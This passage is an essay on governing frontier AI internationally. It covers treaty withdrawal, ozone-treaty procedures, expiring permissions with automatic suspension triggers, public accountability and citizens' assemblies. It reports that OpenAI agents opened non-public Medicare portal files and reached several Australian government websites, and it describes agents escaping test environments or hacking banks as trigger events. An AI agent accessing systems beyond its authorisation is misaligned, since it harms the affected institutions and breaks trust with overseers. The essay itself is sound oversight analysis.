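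Finke's account of older treaties also needs checking. He gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X requires three. He says the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, had a minimum duration of about 14 years, but then says that Japan gave notice at the end of "the 24-year period". The treaty dates from February 1922, Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

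The second error matters more because Finke cites the naval treaty's "relative success" as one reason to omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. But that treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it. Even without such a clause, the general law of treaties would let members leave if all the others consented or, in rare cases, if circumstances had changed fundamentally.

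### Leaving in practice

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it argued that it had already served almost all of the required three months' notice and owed no new notice. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in further breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. When that briefing was written, the treaty's members had issued no statement on the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

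The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, in a more orderly way. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, saying the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and a day later Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another nuclear treaty, which had never entered into force.

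Both treaties allow a member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member has to describe the events, but Helfer explains that such clauses generally let it judge for itself whether the events are serious enough. An AI agreement with the same wording would let any government leave by asserting that a rival was about to overtake it. An independent panel could publish its opinion of the claim before the notice expired. The panel could not stop the departure, but the other members would know whether to prepare for a new race or try to persuade the government to stay.

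Notice periods still have some legal force, since, as Helfer points out, a departing state remains bound until the period ends and stays responsible for earlier violations. Some treaties go further, such as the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves (Huikuri 2023). An AI agreement could similarly require that chips a member bought under its rules remain subject to inspection after the member leaves. But a state can still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did shortly before it announced its withdrawal.

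A delay before withdrawal can also give a country time to change its mind. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until the day after the November 2020 presidential election. His successor rejoined within months, although Trump withdrew again in his second term. A government that feared a secret AI project abroad would probably not accept a delay of more than three years.

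In a study that Helfer describes, only 3.5 percent of 5,416 multilateral agreements from 1945 to 2004 had ever had a member withdraw. That is mildly reassuring, but most of those agreements placed much lighter demands on their members than a cap on frontier AI would.

### The ozone treaty

For almost 40 years, countries have adjusted their limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as the evidence changed, and by Finke's account none has withdrawn. A procedure in the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) made this possible. The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The stricter limit was the default, so the halving would happen unless two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

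The current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires members to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. They can then change the amount and timing of the required cuts. Members receive a proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The decision normally takes effect six months after the members are notified, and it binds those who voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it, because each country accepted the procedure when it joined.

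Originally, the members voting in favour also had to account for at least half of all members' total consumption, which favoured the heaviest users. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that requirement with the two majorities.

In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000 instead of halving it. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the change took effect on 7 March 1991. In 1992 the parties brought the date forward to 1996. Some later changes were tiny, such as the one in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for one group of substitutes.

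Countries can also loosen the Montreal Protocol without abandoning it. They may permit uses they agree are essential, and for years they allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers. An AI council could likewise permit a medical model above the cap without raising the cap for everyone. Members can quickly change the limits only for chemicals already on the protocol's lists, and adding a new chemical takes an amendment that countries have to ratify. The same division would suit AI. The council could change a compute threshold by vote, but countries would have to ratify a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research.

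Ozone was an easier problem in several ways. Scientists can estimate how much damage a tonne of each chemical does, and they can find cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again. Companies could sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Developing countries got extra time and a fund to cover the agreed costs of switching, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

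Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few large producers, and a council could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade rules. But the compute used in training does not measure a model's danger, and air sampling cannot detect secret training. Narrower systems can replace frontier models for some purposes, but are unlikely to satisfy a military that wants the most capable system available. Ozone scientists showed that existing limits were too weak, whereas to relax a limit, AI developers would have to show that it was stricter than necessary, which is harder when tests cannot rule out rare failures.

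AI also advances too fast for the ozone timetable. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two thirds a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years a fixed cap would allow abilities that take 81 times as much compute today. Even during the two six-month waits, the compute needed would fall to a third. An AI agreement could copy the default from 1987, so that the cap would fall by two thirds every year unless the members voted to keep or raise it. An expert panel would check annually whether that rate was still right.

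### Permissions that expire

Developers may expand when a limit expires, but they have to stop or apply again when a permission does. A body that fears irreversible harm should therefore be reluctant to put an end date on its limits and should put one on every permission.

The European Union already authorises genetically modified food for ten years at a time, and some urgently needed medicines for one year at a time while the manufacturer collects more data. A frontier model may need an even shorter period, because people find new ways to misuse it and developers give it new tools. At each renewal, the developer would have to update its safety case with evidence from actual use. An expiry date would not help once the developer had published the model's weights. Permission to train a model could expire once the developer has used a quarter of the planned compute, so that testers could examine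 the unfinished model before the run continued.

Renewal can become a formality if hospitals and banks depend on the model, since no regulator wants to switch it off overnight. The body could decide several months before the renewal date and, if it refused, let existing customers continue using the model for a while with closer monitoring. It would still need to be able to cut everyone off in an emergency.

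The body also needs to hear about problems between renewals. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A permission could extend this duty to attempts that a safeguard blocked. But developers will report less if they could lose the permission over any report. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential programme run by NASA. An AI regulator could similarly respond to an honest report by investigating, and punish concealment much more severely.

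Some events are too urgent to wait for an investigation or a vote. The permission could list them in advance and be suspended automatically if one occurs, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment, somebody stealing the weights, or monitoring failing for more than an hour. Under OpenAI's own guidelines, a training run already pauses when an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long. After an automatic suspension, the developer has to persuade the body to allow a restart, instead of somebody having to persuade the body to act. With triggers written in advance, Anthropic would also have known what could lead to a shutdown in June. The Commerce Department never specified this, even when it lifted the order.

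Automatic triggers will sometimes be wrong. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one needless suspension in a year is 46 percent. An automatic suspension should therefore at first cover only the affected run or function, and engineers from outside the company should review it within a day or two.

Badly chosen triggers can encourage the behaviour they are supposed to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped, the full halt came twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator dropped the rule. A developer close to a capability threshold might likewise rush to finish its training run or stop testing for that capability. To prevent this, independent testers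 should take the measurements on a fixed schedule, and a missed test should suspend the permission as a failed one does.

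## Accountability to the public

Whoever sets or lifts a limit on AI decides how much danger other people will live with. Accountability means that they must explain their decisions to people who can judge and penalise them, for instance by voting them out. Governments that hold competitive elections answer to their voters in this way. A council would answer to voters only through several intermediaries, and some of its members might represent people who cannot vote their government out.

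### From the voter to the council

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a legislature, the legislature supports a government, and the government instructs the delegate who votes in the council. Suppose the majority's wish on AI is passed on correctly nine times out of ten at each of these three steps. The delegate then votes as the majority wants about 76 percent of the time, counting the cases in which two mistakes cancel out. The delegate also has only one vote among several.

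Elections lose information because a vote for a party covers everything the party proposes. Suppose five voters care about taxes, hospitals and slowing down AI. Three of them agree with party A on two of the three issues, each on a different pair, so they vote for A. The other two agree with party B on everything. A wins by three votes to two, although on each issue, including AI, three of the five voters prefer B's position.

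Legislators then have to supervise a government that may know things they don't. If the government refuses a model because of intelligence about a foreign laboratory, legislators may have to take its word. Closed negotiations make this worse, because a minister who comes home with a weak agreement can claim to have fought for a stronger one. But *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) cites David Stasavage's finding that negotiators who bargain in public take more aggressive positions, which makes a breakdown more likely.

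In some countries, people cannot vote out the government that would represent them. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, made up of the United States and China, would represent about a fifth of the world's people. Only the United States, with about 4 percent of the world's population, has competitive elections in which voters could remove their government. Chinese leaders pay attention to public anger, but people who organise against them risk prison.

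### Dahl's doubt

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that better procedures would not solve this problem. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". *On Democracy* (Dahl, 2015) lists the institutions that a large democracy needs, beginning with elected officials who control policy, free and frequent elections, and the freedom to criticise those in power without severe punishment. A council of government appointees lacks the first of these. Electing its members directly would not help much, because each voter would be one among billions and there is no worldwide public debate in which to compare candidates.

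Dahl argued in 1994 that a larger political unit can deal with larger problems but leaves each citizen with less influence over it. He accepted that people might reasonably give up some control to a body that can solve a problem their own government cannot, as long as they take that loss into account. For AI, the loss depends on the country. Barbados's parliament fully controls the country's AI law but has almost no control over a model trained in California, so its voters would give up little by joining a council. American voters would give up more, since their government can already stop most frontier models.

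*A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (2009) points out that the member states of an international body differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies, so it is unclear what democratic control of that body would mean. *The Inconveniences of Transnational Democracy* (2007) compares the usual reasons for shielding international bodies from the public with old arguments for leaving politics to an elite, and proposes a parliamentary body with real power over the World Trade Organization. An AI council could have a similar assembly of national legislators with the right to question its members and reject its budget. Governments would still have to agree on how to allocate seats, and some legislators would come from parliaments that were not competitively elected.

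### Answering to someone other than voters

A council can be accountable to others even without elections. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two views of who is entitled to judge it. On the delegation view, it is the member states, because they gave the council its power, while on the participation view it is everyone the council's decisions affect.

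The two views can conflict. The World Bank says it wants to empower poor people, but Grant and Keohane observe that senior officials who severely antagonise the US government, such as its former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. An AI council would face the same conflict between being accountable to the governments that fund it and host the data centres, and being accountable to the people whose bank an AI agent might break into. The participation view also can't be applied literally. Grant and Keohane note that it would entitle everybody who buys petrol to take part in the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, so the view gives no guidance on whom to invite.

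They identify seven ways of holding the powerful to account that already work to some extent between countries. An AI council could use most of them:

| Mechanism | Who judges | Example for an AI council | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | The chief inspector dismisses an inspector who ignored a warning | Superiors may share the blame |
| Supervisory | Member states | They replace the council's director | Strong states dominate |
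| Fiscal | Whoever pays | A parliament withholds its contribution | The largest payers gain the most power |
| Legal | Courts | A court annuls a refusal made without a hearing | Judges may lack the secret evidence |
| Market | Investors and customers | They abandon a developer that misled the council | Hardly touches the council itself |
| Peer | Similar organisations | A national testing institute publishes a contrary result | It needs access to the model |
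| Reputational | The wider public | Governments stop trusting the council's advice | Slow and diffuse |

All seven mechanisms operate after the event. Grant and Keohane distinguish means of accountability, such as impeachment, from checks on power, such as a president's veto. The prospect of punishment can make officials more careful beforehand, but if a council wrongly allows a system that causes an irreversible catastrophe, sacking its director won't undo the harm. Punishment also falls unevenly. The harm from a dangerous system will be visible, whereas nobody may ever learn that a system the council refused was safe, so officials who fear for their jobs will refuse too often. A council on frontier AI therefore needs to involve the public's representatives before it decides, and to publish what the public loses when it refuses a system.

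Grant and Keohane also argue that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, because states at least delegated power to them. Nobody gave OpenAI the authority to expose Australian government websites to its agents. A council should therefore be compared with the present arrangement, in which companies answer mainly to investors, customers and their home government.

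### When a council would have the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane ask what would give an international body legitimacy, by which they mean a right to rule that people should respect even when they dislike a particular decision. They reject the answer that governments' consent is enough. A tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state may have no real choice, as with joining the World Trade Organization. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, since its conditions don't exist. Their own standard has three parts:

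1. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution.
2. The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide to a significantly greater degree, and follows its own procedures and goals.
3. It gives outsiders the information to check all this, justifies its important decisions publicly, and lets critics challenge the terms on which it answers to anyone.

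The two-member council would struggle with the first part. One of its members is not a democracy, and other countries might join mainly because they feared losing access to chips. Periodic renewal, which Buchanan and Keohane mention as a possibility, would at least let democratic members reconsider. As for benefits, a council that prevented a catastrophe would look the same afterwards as one that prevented nothing.

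Good design could help most with the third part. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, and think outsiders may likewise conclude that something is wrong. An AI council would have a better reason for secrecy, because a full account of how a model broke into a bank is also a set of instructions. The council could publish what the test measured and how often the model succeeded, and keep the method secret.

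Buchanan and Keohane would accept an institution that fails some of these criteria if it could be expected to improve, no better institution were available and the alternative were grim enough. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent will think this exception covers a secretive council of two, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will not. People who disagree about the danger will therefore often disagree about who may govern it.

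### Why not leave it to the experts?

The case for letting specialists decide is stronger than people often assume. Voters have little reason to study AI, because one vote almost never changes an election. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people are entitled to have competent others make the decisions imposed on them, much as a defendant is entitled to a competent jury. Politicians also think about the next election, while the worst risks from AI may come later. And democracies already give experts considerable power. Grant and Keohane describe such officials as trustees, who must use their own judgment within the duties of their office. A judge's duties, for example, can include resisting the people who appointed her.

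In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund gave the democratic reply to experts who claim the right to decide: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient about an operation's risks, but the patient decides whether to have it. Dahl made a similar argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought decisions about these weapons had escaped democratic control because they looked technical, although they depended on moral judgments that strategists had no special training to make. AI specialists likewise have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

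A patient who accepts a risky treatment decides only for herself, but a majority that accepts the risks of wider AI deployment also imposes them on the minority, on foreigners and on children. Voting doesn't make that harmless, but it gives most of the people who bear the risks some say in the decision, which a committee of specialists would not.

Central banks show how elected politicians and experts could divide the work. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent. A committee of nine, most of them economists, sets interest rates to meet it and publishes how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. A parliament could likewise set a risk limit for AI and leave experts to apply it. But nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe as statisticians measure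 inflation every month, so the AI experts could allow too much risk for years without anyone noticing. They would need closer supervision than central bankers.

Too much independence can also make experts irrelevant. Tony Oweke argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments ignore scientists who are completely cut off from them, and that scientists lose credibility when governments interfere too much.

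### Mandates, treaties, judges and secrets

Denmark has one of the strictest systems for controlling how its ministers vote abroad. Before important negotiations in the European Union's Council, the minister must present the government's position to the Danish parliament's European Affairs Committee. The minister may proceed unless parties with a majority of the seats in parliament object. If the negotiations move far from that position, the minister must return for a new mandate. The rule is politically rather than legally binding, but a minister who ignored it could lose office. It is especially effective because Danish governments often lack a majority of their own.

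A parliament could use the same procedure for an AI council. It might tell the delegate to oppose publication of a model's weights unless two independent institutes had tested the safeguards, and leave smaller decisions to the delegate. Legislators would then have a say before the vote, when they can still prevent harm. But if every delegate had rigid instructions, the council might never agree on anything, and its default would apply. A mandate published in advance would also show other governments how much the delegate could concede, so the committee could set the position in private and publish it after the vote.

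Legislatures have their greatest influence when they ratify a treaty. In the United States, ratification needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton had signed it. Critics of the result would call this a warning about accountability, because a minority could have blocked the treaty even if most senators had wanted it. Once a legislature has ratified a council's charter, it may have no say in hundreds of later decisions. Requiring the legislature to renew the charter every five years would restore some of its influence.

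For routine decisions, governments could borrow from American administrative law, which usually requires an agency to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones. An AI council could follow the same steps with a summary of the developer's safety case, taking comments for perhaps 30 days. In an emergency, it could act first and publish its reasons soon afterwards. Anthropic got less than that with the Fable 5 order.

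Courts can help even when an international body claims they have no authority over it. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. He could not see the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the accusations. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, and the committee removed Kadi in 2012. A national court could similarly refuse to enforce an AI council's order against a company that had no hearing. That would protect companies better than the public, since a person who fears a release will usually find it harder to get into court than a developer whose product the council has banned.

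Evidence that cannot be published needs other forms of scrutiny. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party, but generally may not discuss it with that party afterwards. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questions the intelligence agencies in private, and the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. A closed committee on AI should be able to publish its conclusion, without the evidence, on a date that the government cannot change.

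### What the Australian parliament learned from OpenAI

A joint committee of the Australian parliament questioned OpenAI at a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026 about the agent that had opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the committee had 12 members from the governing Labor party, the Liberals and independents.

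The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the agent got into the portal on 18 June, OpenAI found out in August, and the company told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology and explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for their technical counterparts and had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail.

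That admission was probably the most important of the day, because it meant the government had depended entirely on the company to learn of the intrusion. The committee also heard that OpenAI's agents had reached at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Kwon said that OpenAI now reports incidents before it fully understands them, and that it had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia, but the committee had little means of checking either company's account.

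The committee could not impose a penalty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and an Australian committee cannot compel someone in another country to attend. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability requires a standard, information and a sanction. Australia had no mandatory reporting rule for AI incidents, the information came from OpenAI, and the main sanction was embarrassment.

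But the embarrassment led to government action. On 12 October the committee's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair jointly wrote to the prime minister to recommend independent safety audits, expert access to company systems, and deadlines for reporting incidents. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* (2026), they also wanted Australia's signals intelligence agency to get early access to new models from companies that train frontier AI in the country. On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety requirements and a new regulator to enforce them.

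The committee's final report followed later that month with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. The committee would also stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must disclose about unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. That would encourage prompt reporting, but some careless companies would escape penalties. None of this is law yet, and the government did not expect parliament to pass its legislation until early 2027.

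An earlier inquiry achieved less. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that in 2024 an Australian Senate committee complained about technology companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions". The committee recommended a law classifying their general-purpose models as high-risk, but in December 2025 the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws. The difference two years after that inquiry was a breach of a health portal that Australians cared about. Hearings seem to work best after a visible failure that did limited damage, and a council cannot count on getting such a warning first.

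### What publics tell pollsters

Polls are a cheaper way to consult people, and those from 2025 point mostly in one direction:

| Who asked, and when | Sample | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | Over 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Median country: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
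| University of Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries | What kinds of AI regulation are needed? | 76% wanted international laws |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove that systems are safe before release? | 87% yes |
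| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% as fast as possible |

In Australia, a JWS Research survey from August 2026 found that 44 percent of people saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity, while 28 percent were conflicted, according to The Straits Times. Respondents answered before they knew about the Medicare breach.

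The wording and sponsors of these polls matter. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for strict limits, and few people will tell an interviewer that a company shouldn't have to prove its product safe. The institute's 64 percent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it is proven safe, so it doesn't show how many support a permanent ban. Gallup's question is better because it mentions a drawback, slower development, but it leaves that drawback vague. Someone who accepts slower development in general may not accept a delayed cancer drug.

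Pew's survey is awkward for the idea of a two-member council, because the two powers that would run it, the United States and China, were the ones people trusted least to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent of people trusted their own government to do so, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Pew did not poll people in China, so the survey leaves out the public of one of the council's two members.

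These polls are good evidence that a government could propose safety rules without going against its voters, but they give little evidence of support for any particular limit. They would therefore be a weak basis for declaring that the public supports superintelligence. The statement of October 2025 requires that support before anyone builds it.

### An assembly drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly brings together a random sample of people to study a question, hear from experts, debate and make a recommendation, whereas a poll records what people think before they have learned much. Dahl favoured the idea of such assemblies despite his doubts about international democracy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he imagined about a thousand randomly chosen citizens spending a year on a single issue.

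Taiwan held an assembly on AI in March 2024 to advise its digital ministry on deceptive online content, including advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities promote fraudulent investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, with software moderating the discussions. They also questioned experts and answered a survey before and after. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85 percent of them supported the resulting measures. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for their advertisements.

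The result is encouraging, but the question was relatively easy. Most participants had seen such advertisements, hardly anyone defends fraud, and the government already wanted to act. An assembly asked to judge a safety case would depend heavily on whichever experts the organisers invited. Assemblies would be better suited to questions on which experts have no special authority, such as how many months' delay people would accept to halve a given risk.

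Governments have responded very differently to advice from citizens' assemblies. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising abortion in 2017, and 66 percent of voters then approved the change that made this possible in a referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 people "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. At their last session, the members rated the government's uptake of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. A worldwide assembly on climate change met online in 2021 with 100 members from 49 countries, but no government had to respond to it.

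One reason for caution about letting an assembly's decision bind a council is that a randomly chosen assembly can differ from the public by chance. If 45 percent of the public would support a release after the same discussions, a random assembly of 100 would still produce a majority in favour 13 percent of the time. With 1,000 members, that would happen less than once in a thousand times, provided the people who accept the invitation are typical of those who don't. Assembly members also answer to nobody after they go home, whereas voters can remove a bad government. An assembly is also too slow to judge each application.

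A council could instead convene an assembly every few years to recommend a risk limit and the conditions for raising it. The council would have to reply in writing within a fixed time, and each national parliament could debate the reply before giving its delegate a mandate. The assembly's members should come from all over the world, and the organisers would need to ensure that members from China could speak freely.

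### People with no vote in the matter

Most countries do not build frontier AI, and their citizens cannot vote in the countries that do. At the Bridgetown summit, according to allAfrica, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and she said it should. Today the bank would probably have to sue the laboratory, perhaps in an American court.

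States have accepted responsibility for private companies' risks before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object, including a private one, must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would give governments that host developers a financial reason to supervise them. It would be harder to apply because software attacks are harder to trace than satellite wreckage. No payment could make up for the worst outcomes.

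Outsiders could also have a right to be heard before a decision. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a government to notify other countries about projects that may seriously harm their environment, let their people comment, and take those comments into account, but the government still makes the decision. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified possibly affected countries about the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, but Britain went ahead with the plant. A duty to consult is a modest protection, but it would give a country like Barbados more than it has now, and governments could adopt it for large AI releases without creating a council.

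Future people can't comment, sue or vote. In Wales, a 2015 act created a commissioner to speak for them. The commissioner can review how public bodies consider the long term and make recommendations, and the bodies must publish a response, but the commissioner has no veto. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2021, when it held that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it postponed too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The ruling, however, protected the future freedom of people alive today, and the claimants included young people who could go to court themselves.

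A representative of future people on an AI council would face a harder problem than the Welsh commissioner, because it is unclear what future people would want. They would not exist if AI caused human extinction, which is a strong reason for caution. But excessive caution could deprive them of medicines or leave humanity exposed to some other danger. Nobody can ask them which they fear more, and they cannot dismiss a representative who guesses wrong. Giving the representative a right to demand a delay and a written answer would therefore be safer than giving them a vote.
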